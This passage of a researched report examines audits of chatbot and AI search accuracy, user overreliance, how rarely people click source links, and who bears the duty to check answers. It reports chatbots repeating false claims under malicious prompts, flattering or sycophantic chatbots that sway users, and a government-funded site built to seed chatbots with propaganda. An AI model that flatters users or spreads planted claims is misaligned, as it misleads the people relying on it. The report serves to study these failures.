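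Reviewers checked the answers for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. In all, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of some kind, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

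The 20% figure is therefore closer to the share of false answers than the widely quoted 45%, though the 20% includes misquotations as well as wrong facts.

Gemini also raised the headline figure, which would have been about 34% without it. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. But Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors of the four, at 14% of its answers, not counting quotations.

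Gemini's main weakness was sourcing. Many of its answers credited a broadcaster, as in "according to CBC News", without linking to anything from that broadcaster. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. The EBU suspects that Gemini followed the instruction only in how it worded its answers, without changing which sources it used.

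Many of the accuracy problems came from presenting old information as current. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. Asked about bird flu, Copilot used a BBC article from 2006 to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Perplexity found no report by a Georgian broadcaster of Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one.

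The type of question made a large difference. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a smaller version of the test in December 2024, when 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*. Between the two rounds, the share of the answers the BBC graded that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, but chance could explain a change of that size, since the BBC graded only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

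The BBC also used paid versions of three of the chatbots in 2024 but free versions in 2025, which may hide some improvement between the two rounds. However, the organisers chose the 2025 questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which are hardest for chatbots. This may make the improvement look larger than it was.

According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published another round. The 2025 answers came from products such as ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

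### Questions built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots only on false claims that are circulating. In each round, it selects ten claims and puts each one to every chatbot in three ways. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), one prompt is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is a malicious attempt to get past the chatbot's safeguards.

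NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, but the July result in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a different impression. The August figures for debunked claims below are calculated by subtraction.

| Month | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
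| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If NewsGuard had made its annual comparison in July, it would have found that chatbots repeated false claims about as often as the year before and debunked far more of them. Results vary this much partly because each round uses only ten claims, so a single claim that most of the chatbots repeat can raise the rate by several points.

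The rise from August 2024 to August 2025 also looks smaller if we count only the questions that chatbots answered. They repeated the claim in 26% of their answers (18 of every 69) in 2024 and 35% in 2025. That is an increase of about a third, and some of it may be because the questions they used to decline were harder.

Some chatbots were far from the average. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, Anthropic's Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude gave three false answers and Pi gave 17. That difference is probably real, but the difference between Copilot, at about 35%, and ChatGPT is only one or two answers.

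NewsGuard's rates are a poor guide to what ordinary users see because they include responses to malicious prompts. A chatbot that obeyed all of the malicious prompts and answered every other prompt correctly would have a rate of 33%. A person who asks for propaganda and gets it has not been misinformed, though the companies should want to know about such failures.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots gave false answers more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, but its public summary gives no rate, so January's is the latest public figure. It is lower than the 35% reported for August 2025, but the difference is smaller than the change between July and August 2025.

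### Would ordinary search have done better?

A person who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably search the web, where false claims also appear. In mid-July 2026 the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots with web search. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, but no malicious prompts. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had shelled.

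NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR entered them into four search engines. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, the journalists checked whether each answer began by giving the correct response or challenging the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and anything in between counted as "muddled".

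In an NPR test of how well chatbots spot foreign propaganda, the chatbots debunked the false claim about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The remaining answers, roughly 18%, were muddled. In one of them, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video that imitated it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

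The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. NPR counted a page as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with eight false articles and one fact check would pass, although a user might well click on a false article. NPR was also lenient with the chatbots, because it did not count a muddled answer as a failure in this comparison.

Counting the muddled answers would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, but search results have no equivalent category, so that figure can't be compared with the 15%. The numbers are also small, and one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made search look worse on questions about Russian propaganda. The result is still moderate evidence that someone who has heard one of these claims does at least as well asking a chatbot as skimming a page of links.

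AI summaries did worse than either. Most of the 62 that NPR collected debunked the claim, but they left it unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Results varied widely between companies. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 queries and usually got it right, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half and usually got it wrong. DuckDuckGo fell in between.

Google disputed the method, arguing that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google is right that few people search for the bombing of a monastery in Kyiv, but those who do have often just seen the false version, so they are the people a wrong answer is most likely to affect.

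Microsoft replied that it grounds its answers in search results and encourages users to check the sources. Grounding doesn't help much if the search results contain the false claim. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

The test may have been easier than average in one respect, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, Morgan Wack and others found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Full Fact's before-and-after tests suggest the same pattern.

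### More correct answers with less support

In most searches, the user just wants a fact and propaganda isn't a concern. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi tested how accurately Google's AI Overviews answer factual questions. It ran SimpleQA's short questions through Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, and used an AI system to grade the answers. Between the two tests, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 for the most complex questions.

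According to the Times article in the Miami Herald, the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. But the share of correct answers that were ungrounded, meaning the linked pages did not fully support them, rose from 37% to 56%. That means about 54 of every 100 answers were both correct and fully supported in October (85 × 0.63), but only about 40 were in February (91 × 0.44).

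| Out of 100 answers | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by the links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

In February, readers who believed every Overview without checking were misled less often, but readers who accepted only what the links confirmed could use 14 fewer answers in every 100.

Google said the analysis had "serious holes", because SimpleQA itself contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both points may well affect the error rate, but they don't explain the change in it as well, since Oumi used the same questions both times and any mistakes in the answer key would have counted against both versions. The AI grader can also make mistakes, as the Times acknowledges.

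Google's own results fit Oumi's fairly well. Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time on its own, and said that AI Overviews do better because they search first. Kalai and colleagues got the same figure for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending queries into Google from a US server between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 Overviews. They used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited. Human annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

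The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear on those pages, 2.7% contradicted them, and 1.4% concerned points on which the pages disagreed. A claim that does not appear on the cited pages may still be true. One Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. Another said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, although its source explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

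These results partly support Google's 2024 statement that AI Overviews generally don't make things up. Most claims matched their sources, but 2.7% contradicted them. An average Overview contains about 13 claims, so there was roughly one contradicted claim for every three Overviews. By Ji and colleagues' definitions, the contradicted claims are intrinsic hallucinations and those missing from the sources are extrinsic. The 7.0% figure for missing claims is probably too high, because the researchers left out pages from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, which they could not reliably collect. Three of those sites are among the ones Overviews cite most, so some of the missing claims may have had support there, but the excluded pages are less likely to explain the contradicted claims.

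The same arithmetic helps reconcile this study's finding that one claim in nine is unsupported with Oumi's finding that more than half of correct answers are not fully supported. An answer with many claims has many chances to include an unsupported one. If unsupported claims were scattered at random among Overviews of 13 claims each, only about 22% of Overviews would contain none. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the worse Overviews, so the real share is likely higher, but the two findings are compatible.

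Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes draw on several pages and may run related searches in the background. A page the system used but didn't cite might therefore support a claim that the cited pages don't. That would make the claim more likely to be true, but no easier for the user to check.

Better sources may not solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites that Overviews cited had an average credibility of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the sources and whether the Overview matched them. Agnoli and colleagues found a similarly weak link between source quality and answer quality in health Overviews.

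### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The Times article contains a widely repeated estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 571 million an hour. Multiplying that by Oumi's 9% error rate gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour.

The calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, but only 13.7% of queries did in Xu and colleagues' sample. At that rate Google would show about 78 million Overviews an hour, and 9% of those is 7 million. About half of the sample concerned sport, so it isn't typical of all searches. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, so the true figure depends heavily on how people word their searches.

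The 9% is just as uncertain. SimpleQA tests single facts, many of them obscure. Many real searches are easier, while others have no short answer that a grader could mark right or wrong. If only 1% of Overviews were wrong, there would be about 800,000 errors an hour, a small fraction of the published estimate. Nobody outside Google has the data to choose between these figures.

### Why the rates don't compare

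Each audit measured a different kind of failure on a different kind of question.

| Audit | Questions | Graders | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | Common news searches | Journalists | Any significant problem | 45% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Known false claims, a third of the prompts malicious | NewsGuard | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Short factual questions | AI system | Wrong answer | 9% |
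| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | AI system, with human checks | Claim not supported by cited pages | 11% of claims |
| NPR, July 2026 | False state narratives | Journalists | No challenge to the claim | 7% for chatbots |

Even within one audit, the rate depends on what counts as a failure. The chatbots in NPR's audit failed 7% of the time, or about 25% if muddled answers count. NewsGuard's rate for July 2025 is 20%, or 25% if declining to answer counts. NewsGuard calls the higher figure the "fail rate", which treats declining to answer the same as spreading a falsehood. The criteria also differ between audits, so a correct answer with a useless link would fail the EBU's test but pass NewsGuard's.

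The choice of questions matters at least as much. NewsGuard and NPR picked claims they knew to be false, so their rates apply only when a user asks about a false claim. If one question in 100 concerned such a claim (an invented figure), a chatbot that repeated 28% of them would give about three wrong answers per 1,000 questions from this cause. The EBU's questions are closer to everyday use, but they cover only news, and each came with an unusual instruction to use a particular broadcaster's content.

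Some graders also had an interest in the result. The EBU's journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media companies suing OpenAI. Hiding the chatbots' names kept graders from favouring one over another, but they could still be too strict with all of them. Each broadcaster's project team rechecked every significant problem, which will have removed some mistakes, though the teams belonged to the same organisations. NewsGuard promotes its testing in its report on the August 2025 results (NewsGuard, 2025). AI graders have no such stake and can check tens of thousands of claims, but they also make errors.

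Most of the audits also don't compare the answers with what people would otherwise have read. The EBU didn't have its journalists grade news articles or search results by the same five criteria, so we can't tell from its 45% whether people who switched from a search engine to a chatbot became better or worse informed. A newspaper article would presumably have done better on sourcing and quotations, but might also have lost marks for missing context. NPR made this comparison for one narrow type of question, and Bean and colleagues made it for medical decisions.

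### Are the answers getting better?

Accuracy has probably improved. The best evidence comes from Oumi, because it asked the same large set of questions twice. The share of wrong answers fell from 15% to 9% in four months. The BBC's two rounds also suggest improvement but are too small to confirm it. NewsGuard's results vary too much from month to month to show a trend.

All of these tests predate the strongest current models. One of those models, Claude Fable 5.2, gave about half as many wrong answers as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' test. Products that use the newest models are therefore likely to make fewer errors than the audited products did, although recalling facts more accurately doesn't necessarily help a model recognise a satirical page or an old report.

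Sources' support for the answers has not improved in the same way, and it got clearly worse in Oumi's test. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. Poor sourcing may therefore be more of a problem with Google's products than with language models in general, but the BBC's comparison ends in June 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated Oumi's test on Google's competitors.

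Chatbots with web search now refuse questions much less often than they did, and not only in NewsGuard's audits. They refused 3% of questions in the BBC's first round and 17 of 3,113, or 0.5%, in the international study. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have written "we don't know".

Google can avoid answering a query by not showing an AI summary, and it seems to do this for sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for only 7.5% of queries about politics, compared with 39.9% of those about science. Health was an exception among sensitive subjects, with Overviews for 26.6% of queries, almost twice the average.

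Some recent models abstain more when relying on memory, as Gemini 4's low rate of wrong guesses shows. With search on, they may still answer from whatever page they find. Repeating NewsGuard's neutral and leading prompts on the newest models, with search on and then off, would show whether they abstain when they find only an unreliable page.

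## Do people believe the errors, and does checking help?

False answers do harm mainly when readers believe them. In experiments, people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers and become more confident as they do. This is overreliance, in which users accept a system's wrong output because they trust the system more than its accuracy warrants.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people uncritically adopt an AI's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. They tested more than 1,300 people on puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

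Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above those without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points below them when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence, although about half of its answers were wrong.

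If those figures held generally, consulting a chatbot would raise scores on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise them by 21 points. The experiment is therefore a poor argument for avoiding chatbots, but it does show that people are bad at spotting wrong answers.

Overreliance on a chatbot is hard to separate from reasonable trust, because following its advice is usually sensible. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) therefore used questions that its chatbot almost always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer.

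In the first experiment, people without a chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult one declined 6%. In the last experiment, the wrong answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When people were not paid for accuracy, those working alone got 27.5% of the answers right and those with the chatbot got 9.2%, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which rose on average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

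In the last experiment, paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one raised the share of right answers among those who saw the false advice from 7% to 14%. They still declined to answer only 7% of the questions. Language models rarely abstain unless developers train them to, and people who use them seem to stop abstaining too. But leading models often answered most of these film questions correctly, so the experiments show how people react to wrong answers but don't measure how often people will get them.

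People who use the same chatbot for months might learn when to distrust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

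When participants found out after each conversation whether they had answered correctly, they quickly learned which model to trust. The model that had been right then persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. A model arguing for an assigned answer may be more persuasive than one that simply makes a mistake, so these percentages may be higher than in ordinary use, but the effect of feedback should carry over better.

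Shaw and Nave's third experiment also suggests that feedback helps people reject wrong answers. Half of its 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They were far more likely than the others to override bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues paid for accuracy without giving feedback and got a much smaller improvement, so feedback probably accounted for most of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's experiment. Ordinary users seldom get feedback, so someone who read on Google that Bob Marley's museum opened in 1987 will probably never learn that the year was wrong.

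### Friendly wording and confident explanations

In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People who got the answer in a more conversational style found it more credible (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style suppressing people's usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

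Every answer in that experiment was false, so it can't show whether the style also raises trust in true answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested both kinds, giving 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three of them. The chatbot was neutral for half of the participants and warm for the others, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version. Agreement with right answers also seemed to rise, though less clearly, and overall accuracy did not detectably change.

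A chatbot's warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with it in general, rather than worse at telling true from false. That is still a problem if warm chatbots make more mistakes, as they did in the Oxford experiment that retrained five models to sound friendly.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI advice. Adding an explanation can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones, perhaps because it makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Explanations that reflected the model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

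People may also initially trust a machine more than a person. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants accepted advice from a language model 83% of the time and advice from another participant 65% of the time. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

### How often people open the links

Browser logs are better evidence of checking than surveys, because people may misremember or exaggerate what they do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025, collected for the Pew Research Center. When a page had an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no Overview. They ended their browsing session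 after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers collected the Overviews in April, after the searches, and counted only the first three sources in each. The study was not an experiment, so the Overviews may not have caused the whole difference in clicks, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. Two other studies cited by Xu and colleagues found 38% fewer clicks on ordinary results and 33% more searches that ended without a click.

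ChatGPT users rarely follow links to other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed desktop browsing by US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Users followed a link to an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside site from ChatGPT in those ten months.

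This comparison exaggerates the difference in checking. Many ChatGPT sessions involved no web search, so there was nothing to click, while Google users often have to click to get an answer. The monthly rate for ChatGPT also rose during the study, from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%. ChatGPT's search feature was new then, and by November 2026 OpenAI said its search volume was a fifth of Google's, so habits may have changed.

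People seldom click on a chatbot's references, even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT's references, at about 12%, yet the students were mostly very satisfied with the answers. The sample is too small for the exact rates to be reliable.

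Yazan and colleagues saw far more checking. Of their 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People probably check less in everyday life, because each question in the study came with a search button and participants knew that a browser extension was recording the pages they opened. Whether someone checked depended mainly on how much they trusted chatbots in general, and participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They mostly searched for themselves, and only about 1% of the ordinary pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links.

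### Do warnings change behaviour?

Most chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes, but there is little evidence that it works. In one of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no detectable difference to how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. One possible reason, according to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), is that the same standard disclaimer appears on many kinds of answers, so it doesn't show readers which ones to check.

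In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and asked which they would verify. Neither a disclaimer nor cited sources made people more likely to choose an answer to verify, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People mainly wanted to check answers they already doubted. These were stated intentions, but they fit the low click rates in the logs.

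Warning people that a chatbot may be too agreeable can change what they think of it without reliably changing its effect on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust in it, but did not reliably change whether people thought they had been in the right or planned to make amends.

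The stronger banners may still have a small benefit, because their margins of error include effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The study also concerned flattery, which may be harder to discount than a wrong date. It raised the question of whether warnings about hallucinations have the same weakness, but did not test any.

More specific help looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors in three kinds of task after reading about where the system tended to fail. Liao and Sundar compared a small warning icon with a button that let users check whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but clicking the button did. Some participants had to click the button to continue, and nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

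People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, which could explain part of the effect in that group. Because all the answers were false, the experiment doesn't show whether the button would also have made people doubt true ones.

### After someone believes the answer

Most of these experiments end when the participant gives an answer, so they can't show whether anyone repeats the falsehood. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review, only one covered sharing, and it measured participants' intentions to share rather than actual sharing.

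Evidence of onward spread therefore comes mainly from individual cases. People reposted Grok's false answer about the girl in Gaza as proof against newspapers, the Chicago Sun-Times printed titles of books that don't exist, and researchers cited fabricated papers. These cases show that errors spread, and sometimes how, but they are little help in estimating how often, because the typical error may go no further than one chat. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people saw a false answer and how many passed it on, including in conversation and private messages.

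Other AI systems can also repeat an error. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* reports that chatbots including ChatGPT and Gemini have cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI generates with AI. The entry's summary, generated by a language model, states that this has spread misinformation and fabricated sources. But its explanation, also generated by a language model, classifies the case as a hazard because no concrete harm was reported.

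Citing an AI-written page is a problem when the page is wrong, because the citation makes the error look corroborated. Suppose a model invents the date of a battle, an AI-written encyclopedia publishes it, and a second chatbot cites the encyclopedia. The reader now sees a sourced date that no one ever looked up. At least part of this chain does occur. The inaccurate voter guides of October 2026 usually got their false information from AI-generated websites. Nobody seems to have counted how many false answers arise this way.

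Some people publish pages for chatbots to find. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake US think tank whose website published a hundred reports in nine days. The reports totaled more than half a million words, and none named an author. An advertising firm had created the site with money from the Israeli government to try to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The case is good evidence of the attempt, but it doesn't show that any chatbot repeated the material.

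### When models correct false beliefs

The same persuasiveness can reduce misinformation. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and another in which models were better than humans at persuading people of both true and false statements. In their own experiments, models arguing for the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Whether such a conversation helps therefore depends heavily on whether the model argues for the truth.

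The best field evidence on written corrections comes from X's Community Notes, some of which AI programs now write. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one of these programs, which searched the web and X and judged whether there was enough evidence for a note before writing one. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes.

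On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. The advantage was about the same among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced. The program did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a subject Grok has also struggled with.

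X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes, 13% compared with 18% of the human ones. Timing probably explains much of the gap. AI programs can write about a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

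Li and Bakker evaluated their own program, and a helpful rating does not prove that a note is accurate or that it changed a reader's mind. Still, the ratings came from people using X as they normally would, and the result suggests that a model can write useful corrections if it searches for evidence first and can choose not to write one.

### Four ways to check an answer

Two errors from earlier sections show what each method can catch. ChatGPT invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. DuckDuckGo's report that Trump had died of rabies, which relied on the fake news site WKNA49, was a contextual failure.

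| Method | Invented dissertation title | Rabies report |
|---|---|---|
| Open the cited page | No page to open | Misses it, because the page reports the death |
| Look up what others say about the source | No source to look up | Catches it, because no reputable outlet vouches for the site or its story |
| Search for the reference by title | Catches it, because no such dissertation exists | Misses it, because the article exists |
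| Ask the model to review its evidence | May catch it if the model searches | May catch it if the model looks beyond the first page |

Opening the cited page is the best way to find claims that the page doesn't support, as when an AI Overview denied that Yo-Yo Ma was in a hall of fame. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, the cited pages did not support about one claim in nine. Seeing links is not a substitute for opening them, since Suzgun and colleagues found that how often a chatbot cited sources did not predict its accuracy.

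Studies seem to conflict on whether links protect users. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented. Blanchard and colleagues report that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. These findings could both be right, since a link makes checking easier for people who open it and may reassure those who don't.

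A reader checking a source would search for "WKNA49" rather than for Trump and rabies, and then see whether established outlets report the same event. Fact-checkers also investigated the source when they exposed the site that named the wrong hero at Bondi Beach. Searching for the claim itself can backfire. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. In a data void, searching for the claim may turn up only more copies of it.

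In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. But participants chose how to search, so the result doesn't show how accurate they would have been if they had investigated the source. Support for that method comes more from examples like Bondi Beach than from trials with chatbot users.

Searching for the title usually takes a minute and is the quickest way to catch an invented book, paper or court case. Comparing the author and year also helps, since invented references often mix real and false details. The reader then has to open the work to see whether it supports the claim.

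Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends giving the chatbot a "second whack" at the question by asking it to look at the evidence and sources and then summarise them. He told NPR that this usually produces a better response, but NPR's test of chatbots didn't measure the effect. Yazan and colleagues found weak support for it. Participants who sent their chatbot more messages were more accurate overall, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers analysed right and wrong chatbot answers separately.

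The wording of a follow-up request probably matters. In the UNESCO tests, models abandoned many correct answers when a user only disagreed, so "Which sources support this?" is safer than "That's wrong." But a request for evidence can still produce more fabrications if the model has no search tool, as it did for the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca.

Asking a different chatbot has a similar weakness. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted a second AI source were more accurate overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. The second source made no detectable difference when the first had been wrong, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions that chatbots and search results often get wrong in the same way.

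## How far is checking the user's duty, and how far the developer's?

Searching for a book's title takes about a minute, yet people seldom open even the links beside an AI answer. If a user repeats a false answer and it harms someone else, both the user and the developer could have prevented the harm. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany have begun to divide responsibility between users and developers.

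### The argument for a duty to check

The argument that users should check has four premises:

1. Chatbots and AI summaries sometimes give false answers, and users know this.
2. Users choose whether to act on an answer or pass it on.
3. Acting on a false answer or repeating it can harm other people.
4. Checking is often cheap compared with that harm.

If people ought to take easy precautions against foreseeable harm to others, a user who skips an easy check is partly to blame for the harm it would have prevented. For the same reason, drivers ought to look behind them before reversing.

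In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the philosopher W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone on board. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to think it safe on the evidence he had. By that reasoning, a lawyer who files ten unchecked citations from a chatbot has done wrong even if all ten are real. Clifford condemned every belief held on weak evidence, however trivial. The argument for checking doesn't need to go that far, since a private mistake about when Bob Marley's museum opened harms nobody.

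The premise that users know about the errors is true only in a general sense. They may know that some answers are wrong without knowing which. But general knowledge is enough when a mistake would be serious. Someone who knows that one mushroom in a basket of eleven is poisonous should examine all of them before cooking for guests. (In Oumi's February 2026 test, AI Overviews got about one short question in eleven wrong.)

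In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a US gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced a fictitious accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Riehl did the checking expected of users and didn't publish the accusation, but a seat on the foundation's board made the check far easier than it would have been for most people.

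### Speaker or instrument?

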